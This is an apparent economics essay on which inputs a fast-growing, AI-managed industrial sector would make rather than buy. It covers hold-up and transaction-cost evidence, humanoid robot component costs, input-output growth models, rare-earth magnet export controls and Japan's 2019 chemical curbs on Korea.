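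Monteverde and Teece thought Japan might be different, because Japanese car makers were said to enjoy complete cooperation from their suppliers. Klein (2007), in *Firm Boundaries in the Japanese Auto Industry*, describes a later study by Sadao Nagaoka, Yoshihisa Noro and Akira Takeishi, which covers seven Japanese car makers and 54 components from 1984 to 2002. The car makers could make a part, buy it within a *keiretsu* (a group of firms with long-standing ties) or buy it on the open market. They were more likely to choose their keiretsu over the market, and in-house production over the keiretsu, the more specific a part was to one car maker and the more its design depended on other parts. So the same features mattered in Japan, but firms there had the keiretsu as a useful option between making a part and buying it on the market.

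Lafontaine and Slade find similar results in industries from aerospace to shipbuilding. In studies of whether manufacturers make or buy a part, almost none of the statistically significant results contradict Williamson's theory, and they call the weight of evidence "overwhelming". Some of the evidence is less reliable than that suggests, because many of the studies use managers' own ratings of how specialised or complex a part is and compare firms at a single point in time. British manufacturing is also an exception, since firms there were less likely to own their suppliers when the suppliers' industry did a lot of research. This finding favours the rival theory, and the same pattern may hold for inputs such as chips, whose makers have to keep improving them.

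### Which reasons remain when AI does the managing

Nobody has comparable data on firms run by AI, but older theories give some idea of what would change. AI systems could compare thousands of suppliers and negotiate with all of them at once, which would make buying cheaper. They could also coordinate many different plants, which would make in-house production cheaper. Coase saw that the telephone could likewise reduce both costs, and concluded that an invention makes firms larger or smaller depending on which cost it reduces more. Lafontaine and Slade report that on-board computers led to more integration in trucking because they made coordination easier. AI might have the same effect, although it could also do far more of the contracting than those computers.

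When the seller is in the human-run economy, AI handles only the buyer's side of the deal. The sector's purchasing system might reply within seconds and then wait weeks for a supplier's engineers and lawyers. This delay is a modest reason to prefer automated suppliers.

Hold-up would probably remain, and fast growth could make it more serious. AI could write contracts that cover many more contingencies, but it can't make a court rule quickly or a supplier deliver. If a missing part idles $10 billion of new plant that would otherwise earn 70% a year, the sector loses about $19 million a day. A supplier who knows this can demand a high price.

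The sector could protect itself by keeping three months' worth of gearboxes in stock. At an 8% return, that would add $10 to the cost of each $500 gearbox, but at 70% it would add $87.50. Keeping three months' worth of steel would add $140 a tonne at the 70% return. In the invented cases, these added costs strengthen the argument for making gearboxes, but steel is still much cheaper to buy, at $940 a tonne compared with $1,450 to make.

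The know-how that Monteverde and Teece emphasised would be less of a problem if AI systems did the design work for the sector. These systems could keep complete records of every test and give a new supplier the same information as the old one. But those records wouldn't include what the old supplier had learned on its own machines, and tacit knowledge would be especially hard to recover. The rival theory would also apply less strongly if an AI manager improved a plant just as diligently without owning it.

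Taxes and controls on trade would still matter, and so would Stigler's point about scale. However well it is managed, a bearing plant needs enough demand to keep its machines busy. An automated sector could come to provide that demand by itself, but until then it has to buy from plants that also serve other customers.

### Doing without the input

The sector can also redesign its products so that they don't need the input. The windings of electric motors, for example, are usually copper wire, but aluminium works too. Aluminium conducts about 61% as well as copper of the same thickness, so the wire needs a cross-section about 1.6 times as large to carry the same current with the same losses. Since aluminium is much less dense, the wire weighs about half as much. But the motor has to be bigger to hold the thicker wire, so it needs more steel in its core and housing.

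Suppose, with invented prices, that a motor contains $20 of copper: 2 kilograms at $10 a kilogram. An aluminium version uses 1 kilogram of aluminium at $3, plus $25 of extra steel and housing. Spreading a $1 million redesign over 500,000 motors adds $2 to each. The aluminium version therefore costs $30 per motor in place of the $20 of copper, so the redesign pays only if copper rises above $15 a kilogram.

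The extra size matters more in robots than in stationary machines. A heavier motor in a robot's wrist requires stronger motors in its elbow and shoulder, while a pump or a conveyor can easily accommodate a bigger one. The sector would therefore switch to aluminium in stationary machines first and keep copper in its robots' joints. If stationary machines account for 80% of its copper, redesigning them would cut copper purchases to a fifth. The sector could then grow fivefold, which takes about three years at 70% annual growth, before it needed as much copper as before.

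Redesigning equipment to use less copper has costs that the price of copper doesn't reflect. Aluminium forms an insulating oxide on its surface, so engineers would have to change the connections and test whether they overheat after long use. Aluminium smelters also use a great deal of electricity. The sector would need more aluminium and steel, so the change helps only if these are easier to get than the copper they replace.

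Redesign suits a sector with a high internal return because it ties up far less capital than a copper mine and mostly takes design work and testing, which AI could make cheap. Fast growth would also spread a new design quickly. If every new motor used aluminium and the number of motors doubled every 16 months, three-quarters of motors would have the new design after 32 months, even if the sector never replaced an old one.

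## Cost share: actuators, sensors and other robot parts

The make-or-buy formula gives the gain on one gearbox or one tonne of steel. The total gain also depends on how much of each input the sector uses. Cost share measures that use, including both direct and indirect purchases.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sector has a robot plant and a motor plant and buys all its bearings. Every $100 of robots takes $5 of bearings and $40 of motors. Every $100 of motors takes $10 of bearings and wears out $20 of robots. The direct share of bearings in a robot is 5%, and the bearings inside its motors add another 4%. But the motor plant also wears out robots, which contain bearings and motors of their own. If *r* is the value of all the bearings behind a dollar of robots, and *m* the value of those behind a dollar of motors, then

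*r* = 0.05 + 0.4 × *m*

*m* = 0.10 + 0.2 × *r*

The solution is *r* ≈ 0.098 and *m* ≈ 0.12. Bearings therefore account for almost 10% of the cost of a robot, about twice their share on the robot plant's own invoices. Modelling a real economy requires one such equation for each industry, with coefficients taken from input-output tables.

### What the parts of a humanoid cost

Direct spending is easier to find, and the most detailed recent figures are for humanoid robots. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that the parts for one humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000 and divides the cost as follows.

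| Part | Share of parts cost | Outside supply |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | Plenty of motors, few precision gearboxes and roller screws |
| Sensors | 10–20% | Plenty of cameras, few force and touch sensors |
| Computer and controls | 10–15% | Good components, but no standard controller for humanoids |
| Structure | 5–10% | Could become a standard product fairly soon |
| Batteries | 5–10% | Plenty, thanks to electric cars |

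Cooling, wiring and other items make up the rest of the cost. The parts in a robot's hands are mostly counted as actuators and sensors, and they can be a large share of both. McKinsey counts 28 joint actuators in the body of Tesla's Optimus and another 50 in its latest hands.

The research firm SemiAnalysis published a much lower estimate. In *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026) examined the design of the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, and asked manufacturers and buyers what each component costs. They estimated that the parts cost $8,976 in total. They put actuators at 50–70% of the parts cost of a humanoid. Actuators are the most expensive item in both estimates, although the totals differ by a factor of three to seventeen.

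Unitree's accounts offer a rough check on Knuhtsen and colleagues' estimate, in which parts come to 33% of the $27,300 price they use. *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (郑, 2026) reports that the company's gross margin on humanoids was 63.18% in 2025, which leaves about 37% of revenue for production costs. The two figures fit fairly well, since production costs also include assembly. But Unitree's margin is an average across several models, and Binder mentions a G1 price of only about $13,500.

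The G1 is also small, at 132 centimetres tall and 35 kilograms, half the weight of Unitree's full-size H2 (Unitree prospectus, 2026). It uses a simple type of gearbox, and its parts come from China, where components can cost 20–40% less than Western equivalents, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Most other humanoids are larger, and their makers order custom parts in small numbers.

Some published totals measure different things. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley figure of roughly $200,000 per unit today, falling to $50,000 by 2050. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026) projects $20,000–30,000 for an advanced humanoid, including the cost of training it. The cost shares are more useful than the totals for working out which inputs the sector would learn to make first, and they seem more reliable.

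When an input makes up a larger share of a robot's cost, the sector can justify learning to make it while building fewer robots. Suppose a robot's parts cost $30,000, including $15,000 for actuators and $2,250 for the battery, and the sector could make either for 40% less, including the cost of the plant. It would save $6,000 per robot on actuators and $900 on batteries. If learning costs the same as in the earlier gearbox example, the savings must reach $31.5 million a year to justify it. That would take 5,250 robots a year for actuators and 35,000 for batteries.

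### Gearboxes and roller screws

An electric motor spins fast but with little torque, or turning force, so most robot joints need a gearbox that trades speed for torque. Robot makers who want a compact, precise joint often use a strain-wave gearbox. In this design, the motor turns an oval plug inside a thin steel cup with teeth on the outside. The plug bends the cup so that its teeth mesh with those of a rigid outer ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the plug moves the cup by two teeth, so the joint turns at a hundredth of the motor's speed.

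The cup is hard to make because it has to flex on every turn for years without cracking or losing its shape. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a process of about 13 steps, including several hours of heat treatment to make the steel flexible enough and hobbing, in which a rotating cutter shapes the teeth to within micrometres. The Japanese company Harmonic Drive took decades to perfect the process. Many in the industry think its Chinese competitor Leaderdrive, after more than twenty years, still makes less reliable gearboxes, although they sometimes cost a third as much.

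Precision cutting and inspection seem to limit output more than steel supply. McKinsey notes that a manufacturer needs dedicated tools and measuring equipment, and that customers take a long time to approve a new source. The sector could shorten approval because it would be its own customer, but it would still have to run gearboxes long enough to find out whether they wear out early.

A planetary roller screw converts a motor's rotation into a straight push, for example to bend a knee. Several threaded rollers sit between a threaded shaft and a threaded nut and spread the load over many points of contact. Manufacturers typically harden the steel before grinding the threads, because hardening distorts the metal. Grinding is probably the slowest step, especially inside the nut, where the grinding wheel has little room. McKinsey considers roller screws a worse bottleneck than strain-wave gearboxes,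 since only a few specialised firms make them and robot makers have few substitutes.

Unitree avoided the strain-wave gearbox by using a larger motor and a simple planetary gearbox, in which small gears circle a central one. The gear ratio is usually below 20:1. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that this kind of actuator can cost up to 80% less, and that many suppliers can cut the gears on ordinary machines. Its gears are also more efficient, at 95–98% compared with 85–90%.

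The disadvantage of a lower gear ratio is heat. If a 10:1 gearbox replaces a 100:1 gearbox, the motor has to produce ten times the torque. The same motor would need about ten times the current and produce about a hundred times the heat, because heat rises with the square of the current. A larger motor with more copper reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Early G1s could hold two or three kilograms with bent arms for two or three minutes, then had to cool for about half an hour. After two years of changes to the motors and cooling, G1s can carry five kilograms for 10 to 15 minutes.

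An automated sector could make the same choice. It might build simple planetary actuators early, use them wherever their weight and heat are acceptable, and keep buying strain-wave gearboxes for joints that need to be small and precise.

### What robot makers produce themselves

According to its prospectus, Unitree assembles its robots and their core components itself. Outside firms make most of the mechanical parts to its designs, and it contracts out most circuit-board assembly, plastic moulding and some machining. So although Unitree develops its own motors, gearboxes, hands and laser scanners, it buys much of what goes into them.

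Business Case Weekly's *BCW 35* traces Unitree's decision to make its own motors to 2017 and 2018, when custom components were expensive and dealing with suppliers took a long time. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, found it cheaper to build a motor than to order one. KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?* adds that the company uses the same joint drives in its humanoids and four-legged robots, which spreads the learning cost over more units. Unitree now plans to do more of the gear design and precision machining itself, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

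Unitree has also begun to automate the assembly of joint motors, the most expensive part of a robot. Its prospectus describes a small pilot in early 2026 in which its AI model did this and other tasks in the company's own factory. Motor assembly is probably a good place to start, because outside firms have already done most of the precision machining.

Tesla designs its own motors and gearboxes for Optimus and has adapted the computer from its self-driving cars, according to McKinsey. But it also buys from Chinese suppliers, Knuhtsen and colleagues report, so designing an actuator doesn't mean making all of it. Agility Robotics, an American company, started with standard motors for its robot Digit and had to modify them heavily to fit its own leg modules. Most humanoid makers buy their AI computers, usually from Nvidia. UBTECH still relies on partners for manufacturing but is trying to bring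 motors and gearboxes in-house.

These companies seem to follow a similar order, taking over the design and assembly of actuators first, then some of the machining, and leaving chips to others. Cost share predicts the start of this order but not the rest. Computers and controls cost more than the structure or the battery, yet very few robot makers have tried to make their own.

McKinsey says robot makers build their own actuators because nobody sells suitable ones in large numbers. Suppliers won't invest in special production lines until they can count on large orders for several years. Once they can, McKinsey expects robot makers to buy more parts, beginning with structures, batteries and computers, and to give up control of actuators and force sensors last. This is close to Stigler's argument that specialists take over as an industry grows. If McKinsey is right, today's in-house production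 partly reflects a small market, and a growing automated sector might find good actuators easier to buy than Unitree did.

Knuhtsen and colleagues compare Unitree with two older Chinese companies. The drone maker DJI started with the flight controller, then moved on to making camera mounts, motors and motor controllers. The car maker BYD made battery cells, which can account for 30–40% of the parts cost of an electric car, and later added motors, power electronics and bodies. Both cases fit the rule of starting with the most expensive part, but they are weak evidence for it. BYD was already a battery company when it began to make electric cars, so it didn't pick batteries for their share of a car's cost. DJI's flight controller was also the most difficult part, so DJI may have started with it for that reason rather than its cost. Both companies are also famous because they succeeded, so they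 don't show how often companies that start this way fail.

### How fast outside suppliers could expand

The decision to make actuators also depends on how many the human-run economy could supply. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate this in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. They suppose that robots can suddenly do most manual work, and ask how quickly ordinary companies with human engineers and workers could meet the demand for robots. They mostly leave out robots that build robots.

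Part of the evidence comes from earlier surges in demand. American output of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. In the cases judged most comparable, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. Applying the same increase to robot arms, wheeled robots and drones gives doubling times of 10 to 16 months. Humanoids are too new for this method to be reliable. Their output doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025, but reached only about 16,000 a year.

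For humanoids, Denain and Rivière therefore also count components. They divide the world's yearly output of each part by the number in one robot, on the generous assumption that robots get the entire supply. The world makes about 3 million high-precision planetary gearboxes a year, and their typical humanoid needs six, so that output is enough for 500,000 robots. The output of cycloidal gearboxes, another precision type, is enough for the same number. Output of torque sensors and of high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position, would be enough for 1.25 million robots, roller screws for 1.5 million and servo motors for about 4.5 million.

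These are upper limits for a fairly simple robot, and the public data on some components are poor. More dexterous hands could triple the number of gearboxes per robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* uses a cruder method, counting one humanoid as four industrial arms, so the 500,000 industrial robots installed in 2023 would correspond to 125,000 humanoids. The article concludes that supply chains can support near-term plans. It also quotes a former Agility executive who thinks weak demand is the bigger problem, though that wouldn't apply to a sector that builds robots for its own use.

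Denain and Rivière think that gearbox output could grow ten- to thirtyfold under a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. If the shock came at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think that more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Construction would take up much of the first year, because new factories take six to nine months to build in China at best and more than two years in most Western countries.

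They are more optimistic about gearboxes than McKinsey is because gearboxes need accuracy in micrometres rather than the nanometres required for chips, and gearbox plants don't need clean rooms. Chinese manufacturers are also expanding aggressively. Still, Leaderdrive's long effort to match Harmonic Drive suggests that output could grow faster than quality.

Tenfold growth between early 2026 and the end of 2030 is a little over 60% a year. Current expansion plans imply a fourfold increase, or about 35% a year. If an automated sector starts by using 1% of the world's precision gearboxes and doubles every year, it would need the entire output in about seven years if production stayed flat. Production growth of 35% a year would postpone that to about twelve years, and growth of 60% to about twenty-one, if suppliers could sustain it for that long. Gearbox makers could therefore delay the shortage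 for years, though other customers would be competing for the same gearboxes.

### From the robot to the whole sector

The sector has to build factory buildings, machine tools, furnaces and power stations as well as robots, so a component that dominates the cost of a robot may be a small share of the total cost. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of that total.

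Binder starts with American input-output tables for 398 industries and adds data on how much plant each industry uses and how fast that plant wears out. To replace workers, each industry buys computing in proportion to its spending on labour, and robots in proportion to its spending on physical labour. The main case assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 and works almost around the clock, so it replaces about four full-time workers. The AI that controls it runs in a data centre. The model then finds the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together if they reinvest everything.

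In symbols, the calculation looks for the largest growth rate *g* that satisfies

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *x* lists the output of every industry. *Ax* is what the industries use up as materials and services, *Dx* replaces worn-out plant, and *gKx* is the new plant they need to grow. Suppose there is only one industry, and each dollar of its yearly output uses 50 cents of materials, wears out 10 cents of plant and requires 80 cents of plant in total. The remaining 40 cents can enlarge the plant by half, so the industry grows by 50% a year. With 398 industries, the solution also gives the mix of output that allows the fastest growth.

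| Industry | Share of US output today | Share in the self-expanding economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

Construction, machinery and the two metal industries make up about half of output. Robots account for 1.4%, so if actuators are 40–70% of a robot's cost, robot actuators make up less than 1% of output. Machinery is about twelve times as large as robot manufacturing. Judged by cost share, a sector that already makes its robots' actuators should turn next to machine tools and building materials, even though neither would rank highly in a list of robot parts.

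The figures are shares of total output, including what industries sell to one another, so they aren't exactly cost shares as defined above. Binder also warns against taking them too literally, because prices would change as the economy rebalanced. The industry names hide some overlap, since American statistics class industrial gears and drives as machinery, and machine tools need motors, bearings and screws just as robots do. A plant that makes these parts would serve a much larger market than robots alone, which strengthens the case for building it early.

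Robots are a small share of costs only if they are cheap. Binder's later article on the industrial explosion treats a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips as unimportant. But in the series, with plants staffed around the clock, robot bodies that cost ten times as much and ten times the computing cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. A $300,000 robot isn't far above Morgan Stanley's figure for today's robots. An early sector that builds expensive robots in small numbers would therefore gain more from cheaper actuators than a mature one would.

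### Cheap parts that can stop production

Cost share measures how much the sector could save by making an input, not how much it would lose if deliveries stopped. At a wage of $30 an hour, Binder values the work of a robot that runs around the clock at about $260,000 a year, or $700 a day. If the robot can't leave the factory because an encoder is missing, the sector loses that $700 a day whether the encoder costs $20 or $2,000.

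The output lost to a shortage depends on how easily the sector can do without the missing part. Suppose one kind of sensor accounts for 0.1% of costs and deliveries fall 10% short. If every robot needs a full set, robot output falls by 10%. Many economic models instead use the Cobb–Douglas function, which assumes that other inputs can make up for much of the shortage. Output would then fall by only about 0.01%. Factories can't change their designs in the first weeks or months of a shortage, so they are close to the first case. Given enough time, engineers may find a way to use fewer sensors or a different kind.

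Input-output tables assume fixed proportions, so in principle they should capture the first case. But Binder's model lets every industry expand as soon as it has the plant and inputs. It estimates a robot factory's purchases by averaging those of the machinery, electronics, vehicle and electrical-equipment industries, so it can't show a shortage of one sensor.

Force sensors are a minor purchase, but they could be hard to obtain in large numbers. A six-axis sensor, which might sit in a robot's wrist, measures pushes and twists in every direction. To calibrate one, the manufacturer applies known loads along each axis and records the readings. McKinsey notes that this calibration takes special equipment, that little of the production is automated, and that car and phone makers don't buy enough similar sensors to have built up the industry. Cameras, by contrast, are plentiful. Denain and Rivière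 put world output at 7 billion a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of that.

Elon Musk has said that a shortage of magnets affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem*, a humanoid's magnets contain only 0.92 kilograms of the main rare-earth metals. A ranking by cost share would place these metals near the bottom.

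Cheap parts cost little to stockpile. If capital has to earn 70% a year, keeping a year's supply of a $20 sensor adds $14 to the cost of each robot. But in a sector that doubles every year, a stock equal to twelve months' use at today's rate lasts only about nine months. That might be long enough to redesign a robot's wrist around another sensor, but probably not to learn to make the original.

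## Supply risk: magnets, rare earths and speciality chemicals

Supply risk for a cheap part takes two forms, which call for different defences. In a *refusal*, a seller or a government stops deliveries, as several governments have done with chip-making machines. A refusal can begin and end overnight, so the sector may only have to get through a few months. In an *incapacity*, sellers are willing to fill the order but can't expand fast enough. Incapacity builds up slowly and gets worse every year for a sector that keeps doubling.

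### How governments score supply risk

Several governments publish lists of raw materials whose loss would hurt their industries. The European Commission's *Study on the Critical Raw Materials for the EU 2023* lists a material as critical if it scores at least 1.0 for supply risk and at least 2.8 for economic importance.

The supply-risk score begins with a concentration index, the sum of the squared market shares of the producing countries. China made 94% of the world's sintered magnets (the strong kind used in motors) in 2024, and Japan about 5%. If one other country made the remaining 1%, the index is

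0.94² + 0.05² + 0.01² ≈ 0.89

The index would be 1 with a single producer and 0.2 with five equal producers. It was about 0.5 in 2005, when China and Japan each made about half of these magnets.

The Commission then adjusts for how well each producing country is governed, for recycling and for substitutes. Its full formula also weighs world production against the EU's actual suppliers. If the EU imports all of a material, buys it from the same countries as everyone else, and rates those countries' governance equally, the formula reduces to

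*score* = *C* × *G* × (1 − *R*) × *S*

*C* is the concentration index, and *G* is a governance rating from 0 (best) to 10 (worst). *R* is the European Commission's end-of-life recycling input rate, the share of demand that recycled material can satisfy. *S* is below 1 if users can switch to something else.

With invented values of 5.5 for governance, 1% for recycling and 0.95 for substitution, magnets score about 4.6. Raising recycling to 30% would lower the score to 3.2. Adding a second country with half the market would instead lower it to 2.6, so in this formula one large new producer reduces the score more than a large increase in recycling does.

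The American method differs by counting substitutability towards a material's importance instead of its supply risk. The Department of Energy's *What Are Critical Minerals and Materials?* lists five supply-risk factors. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the planned weights for the 2026 assessment are 40% for basic availability, 20% each for producer diversity and for political and regulatory factors, and 10% each for competing demand and for dependence on other markets.

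None of these scores is a probability. Magnet production was concentrated in China for years while buyers elsewhere got all the magnets they wanted. Most of the EU formula also concerns suppliers refusing to sell. It doesn't measure how fast producers could expand, because it wasn't designed for a customer that doubles every year.

The US Geological Survey's method is the most useful for a make-or-buy decision because it estimates the financial loss that various trade disruptions would cause to the American economy (USGS, 2025). The agency's *2025 Draft List of Critical Minerals* puts dysprosium and terbium in the highest risk class and neodymium one class lower. A strong magnet contains far less dysprosium than neodymium, so the supply risk is highest for an ingredient used in small amounts.

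### China's controls on rare earths and magnets

Rare earths are 17 metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from each other because they are chemically so alike. The strongest permanent magnets combine neodymium with iron and boron. Magnet makers often add a little dysprosium or terbium, two of the "heavy" rare earths, so the magnet keeps its strength in a hot motor.

On 4 April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and for magnets that contain them. The International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements* reports that magnet exports fell sharply in April and May, and that some carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere cut output or shut production lines for a time. GII Research's *Global Rare Earth Magnets Market* lists Ford's Chicago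 plant among those that stopped, and Tesla's Optimus among the products affected. China then granted licences and exports recovered, but buyers kept paying a premium for magnets from outside China.

In October 2025, China announced much broader controls that added five more rare earths and a wide range of processing equipment. They would have required licences even for foreign products containing more than 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value. Redesigning a product to avoid restricted elements protects a buyer only as long as the seller doesn't restrict the substitute too. For example, one of the five added rare earths was holmium, which many magnet makers had begun to use in place of the elements restricted in April.

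After Presidents Trump and Xi met, China suspended the October controls for a year. On 9 November 2026, it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. But the April 2025 licensing rules were never part of the suspension, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out, and were still in force at the start of December. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that a separate ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended until 27 January 2027.

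The worst shortages in late 2026 are in Japan. In January, China tightened its controls on exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses, including rare earths. China exported no dysprosium or terbium oxide to Japan this year, according to Chinese customs data in Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026). *Yttrium's 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen* (Kern, 2026) cites a European yttrium price of about $1.15 million a tonne, compared with $9,144 in China. Dysprosium oxide cost about 16 times as much in Europe as in China at the end of September, according to one agency, and about five times as much in late August, according to another. Very little material is traded outside China, so these prices are rough.

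Even extreme rare-earth prices would barely raise the cost of a robot. If a humanoid's motors need 50 grams of dysprosium oxide, the oxide would cost $175 at September's average European price of $3,500 a kilogram. That is less than 1% of the cost of a robot with $30,000 of parts. IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) estimates that tripling rare-earth prices would raise the cost of a car by only 0.1%. The problem for manufacturers in 2025 was that for some weeks they couldn't get magnets at all.

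A sector's risk of being refused an input depends on where it is. UBTECH's robot plant in Liuzhou can buy magnets from Chinese factories without an export licence, but its supply of advanced chips is at greater risk. For an American sector, magnets would be the greater risk, so the two might start by making different inputs.

### How long replacement capacity takes

MP Materials in the United States and Neo Performance Materials in Estonia opened magnet plants in 2025, and companies have announced about 14 entirely new ones outside China. These are small additions. According to the IEA, existing capacity outside China and Myanmar covers 45% of those regions' mining needs, 20% of their refining needs and 14% of their magnet needs.

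Refining and magnet production are further behind than mining, although mining gets the most attention. According to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*, planned refining outside the dominant producers would handle about two-thirds of expected mine output by 2035, and planned magnet production only a third. A country could therefore open mines and still have to send the ore to China for processing.

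Making a magnet from ore takes five main steps:

- A refinery dissolves the concentrated ore and separates the elements into pure oxides. The heavy ones can need up to 40 times as many separation stages as the light ones.
- A metal plant turns the oxides into metal, usually by passing a current through molten salt.
- A caster melts the metal with iron and boron and cools it in thin strips, which a mill grinds to powder.
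- A press lines up the grains of powder in a magnetic field, and a furnace fuses them into a solid block.
- Machines cut the block, and a further treatment spreads dysprosium or terbium along the boundaries between the grains, where a little of it does the most good.

China makes most of the machines for these steps, as well as most of the magnets. Outside China, equipment for making the metals, alloys and magnets can cost 5 to 12 times as much and often takes two to three times as long to arrive. The IEA counts only one supplier outside China for the grain-boundary treatment. New producers also lack data on how different ores behave in separation, and they can learn much about running a sintering furnace only from practice.

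New rare-earth mines take about eight years to develop on average. S&P Global puts the average at 17.9 years for mines of all kinds that opened between 2020 and 2024. Lynas, the main Australian producer, doesn't expect to make yttrium until 2028, three years after the first controls.

A more optimistic Reuters analysis of IEA data, reproduced in Vinachem's *US set to narrow its rare earth gap, others not so much* (2025), projects that the United States will meet about 95% of its own rare earth demand by 2030. The projection covers only the four main magnet elements and assumes that every project opens on schedule. The analysis also projects that China will still dominate the processing of heavy rare earths.

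An automated sector could need more rare earths than the world can supply, even if China lifted every export control. A million humanoids, at 0.92 kilograms of rare-earth metals each, need about 1% of the magnet rare earths that the world used in 2024. The IEA expects demand under current policies to grow by a third between 2024 and 2030, or about 5% a year. If supply grew at that rate and the sector's needs doubled every year, starting from 1% of supply, it would need the entire supply in about seven years, less time than it takes to open an average new mine. Unless robots can build mines much faster than people do, the sector would have to start on one while it was still buying a small share of the supply.

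### Japan's curbs on three chemicals

From 4 July 2019, Japan required exporters selling three chemicals to South Korea to apply for approval for each contract, which could take about 90 days. They had previously used general licences that covered many shipments. Japan said it had concerns about Korea's handling of sensitive goods. Korea saw the move as retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

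The chemicals were hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon wafers; photoresist, a light-sensitive coating that chip makers use to print circuits; and fluorinated polyimide, a tough, clear film for flexible screens. According to the Korea International Trade Association, Japan supplied about 44% of Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride, 92% of photoresist and 94% of fluorinated polyimide in early 2019. If Korean firms had ranked the three by Japan's share of imports, they would have replaced hydrogen fluoride last.

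Korean manufacturers replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride first. LG Display switched its screen factories to Korean suppliers within a few months. Soulbrain, a Korean chemical company that already made a liquid form, expanded production of a grade pure enough for advanced chips by early 2020, and SK Materials began mass production of the gas in June 2020. Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell by roughly four-fifths between 2018 and 2021. This happened partly because Japan held up licences for hydrogen fluoride longest, and partly because Korean firms were already close to making what they needed. They mainly had to purify it further, though much of the raw material still came from China.

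Photoresist was harder to replace. Korean companies made older kinds, but the kind needed for the most advanced chips, which works with extreme ultraviolet light, came almost entirely from Japanese companies. Samsung bought some from a plant in Belgium that was partly Japanese-owned. The American company DuPont agreed to develop and make photoresist in Korea, and a Japanese producer expanded its Korean plant. The Korean firm Dongjin Semichem had its own version ready for Samsung at the end of 2021, two and a half years after the curbs began. In 2022, Japan still supplied more than three-quarters of Korea's photoresist imports.

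Fluorinated polyimide mattered less because folding phones were a small market and Korean companies had already begun building plants for similar films. Samsung also covered the screen of its next folding phone with very thin glass.

Korean chip factories kept running throughout. Japan went on granting licences, some within weeks, and lifted the curbs on all three chemicals in March 2023, so the case doesn't show how Korea would have coped with a complete ban. Still, it shows that a threat to supply can push firms to make an input themselves, and that they may start with the one that is easiest to learn to make. Hydrogen fluoride had the least concentrated supply of the three, and Japanese producers permanently lost much of their Korean business in it.

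### Should the sector make its riskiest input first?

The case for starting with the riskiest input depends on five premises:

1. The sector can tell in advance which input is most likely to stop arriving.
2. Losing that input would stop a large part of the sector's growth.
3. The sector can learn to make it before deliveries fail.
4. Making it wouldn't leave the sector just as dependent on some other seller.
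5. Nothing cheaper protects the sector as well.

There is good reason to think the sector could foresee a cutoff in its magnet supply and would suffer badly from one. China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, and a motor designed around strong magnets is useless without them. Governments might also become more willing to refuse supply as the sector grew, if they came to see it as a military or economic threat. The risk would then be greater than it was in past trade disputes.

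Learning in time is much less certain. Korean firms managed it with hydrogen fluoride because they already had most of the skills. A sector that had never separated rare earths would need specialised equipment and then years of practice, unless AI could shorten that time. It would have to begin well before supply was refused, so it would have to choose the input while the evidence of danger was still weak.

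Making an input yourself removes the supply risk only if you can also get what you need to make it, including spare parts for the machines, and this condition often fails. A magnet factory in Texas still needs dysprosium, and it may need a press or a caster from China, whose export controls have covered much of the technology for making magnets since 2023. Korean companies that purified hydrogen fluoride still bought the raw chemical from China.

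Stocks, second suppliers and redesigns may offer cheaper protection. Japan has tried all three since 2010. It holds strategic stocks, a government-backed company put about 200 million Australian dollars into Lynas, and the country uses 30% less rare earth than it did in 2010. A second supplier has to sell the elements that the first might withhold. Japan's measures made it less dependent on China overall but left a gap in heavy rare earths, where the 2026 shortage appeared.

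### What protection costs

Suppose a sector spends $200 million a year on magnets containing 1,000 tonnes of rare earths. Suppose also that each year there is a 10% chance that deliveries stop for nine months, costing the sector $1 billion a month in lost output. The 10% is a crude estimate from two Chinese refusals in about sixteen years, and nine months is roughly how long Japan had gone without Chinese dysprosium oxide by autumn 2026. The expected loss is 0.1 × 9 × $1 billion, or $900 million a year.

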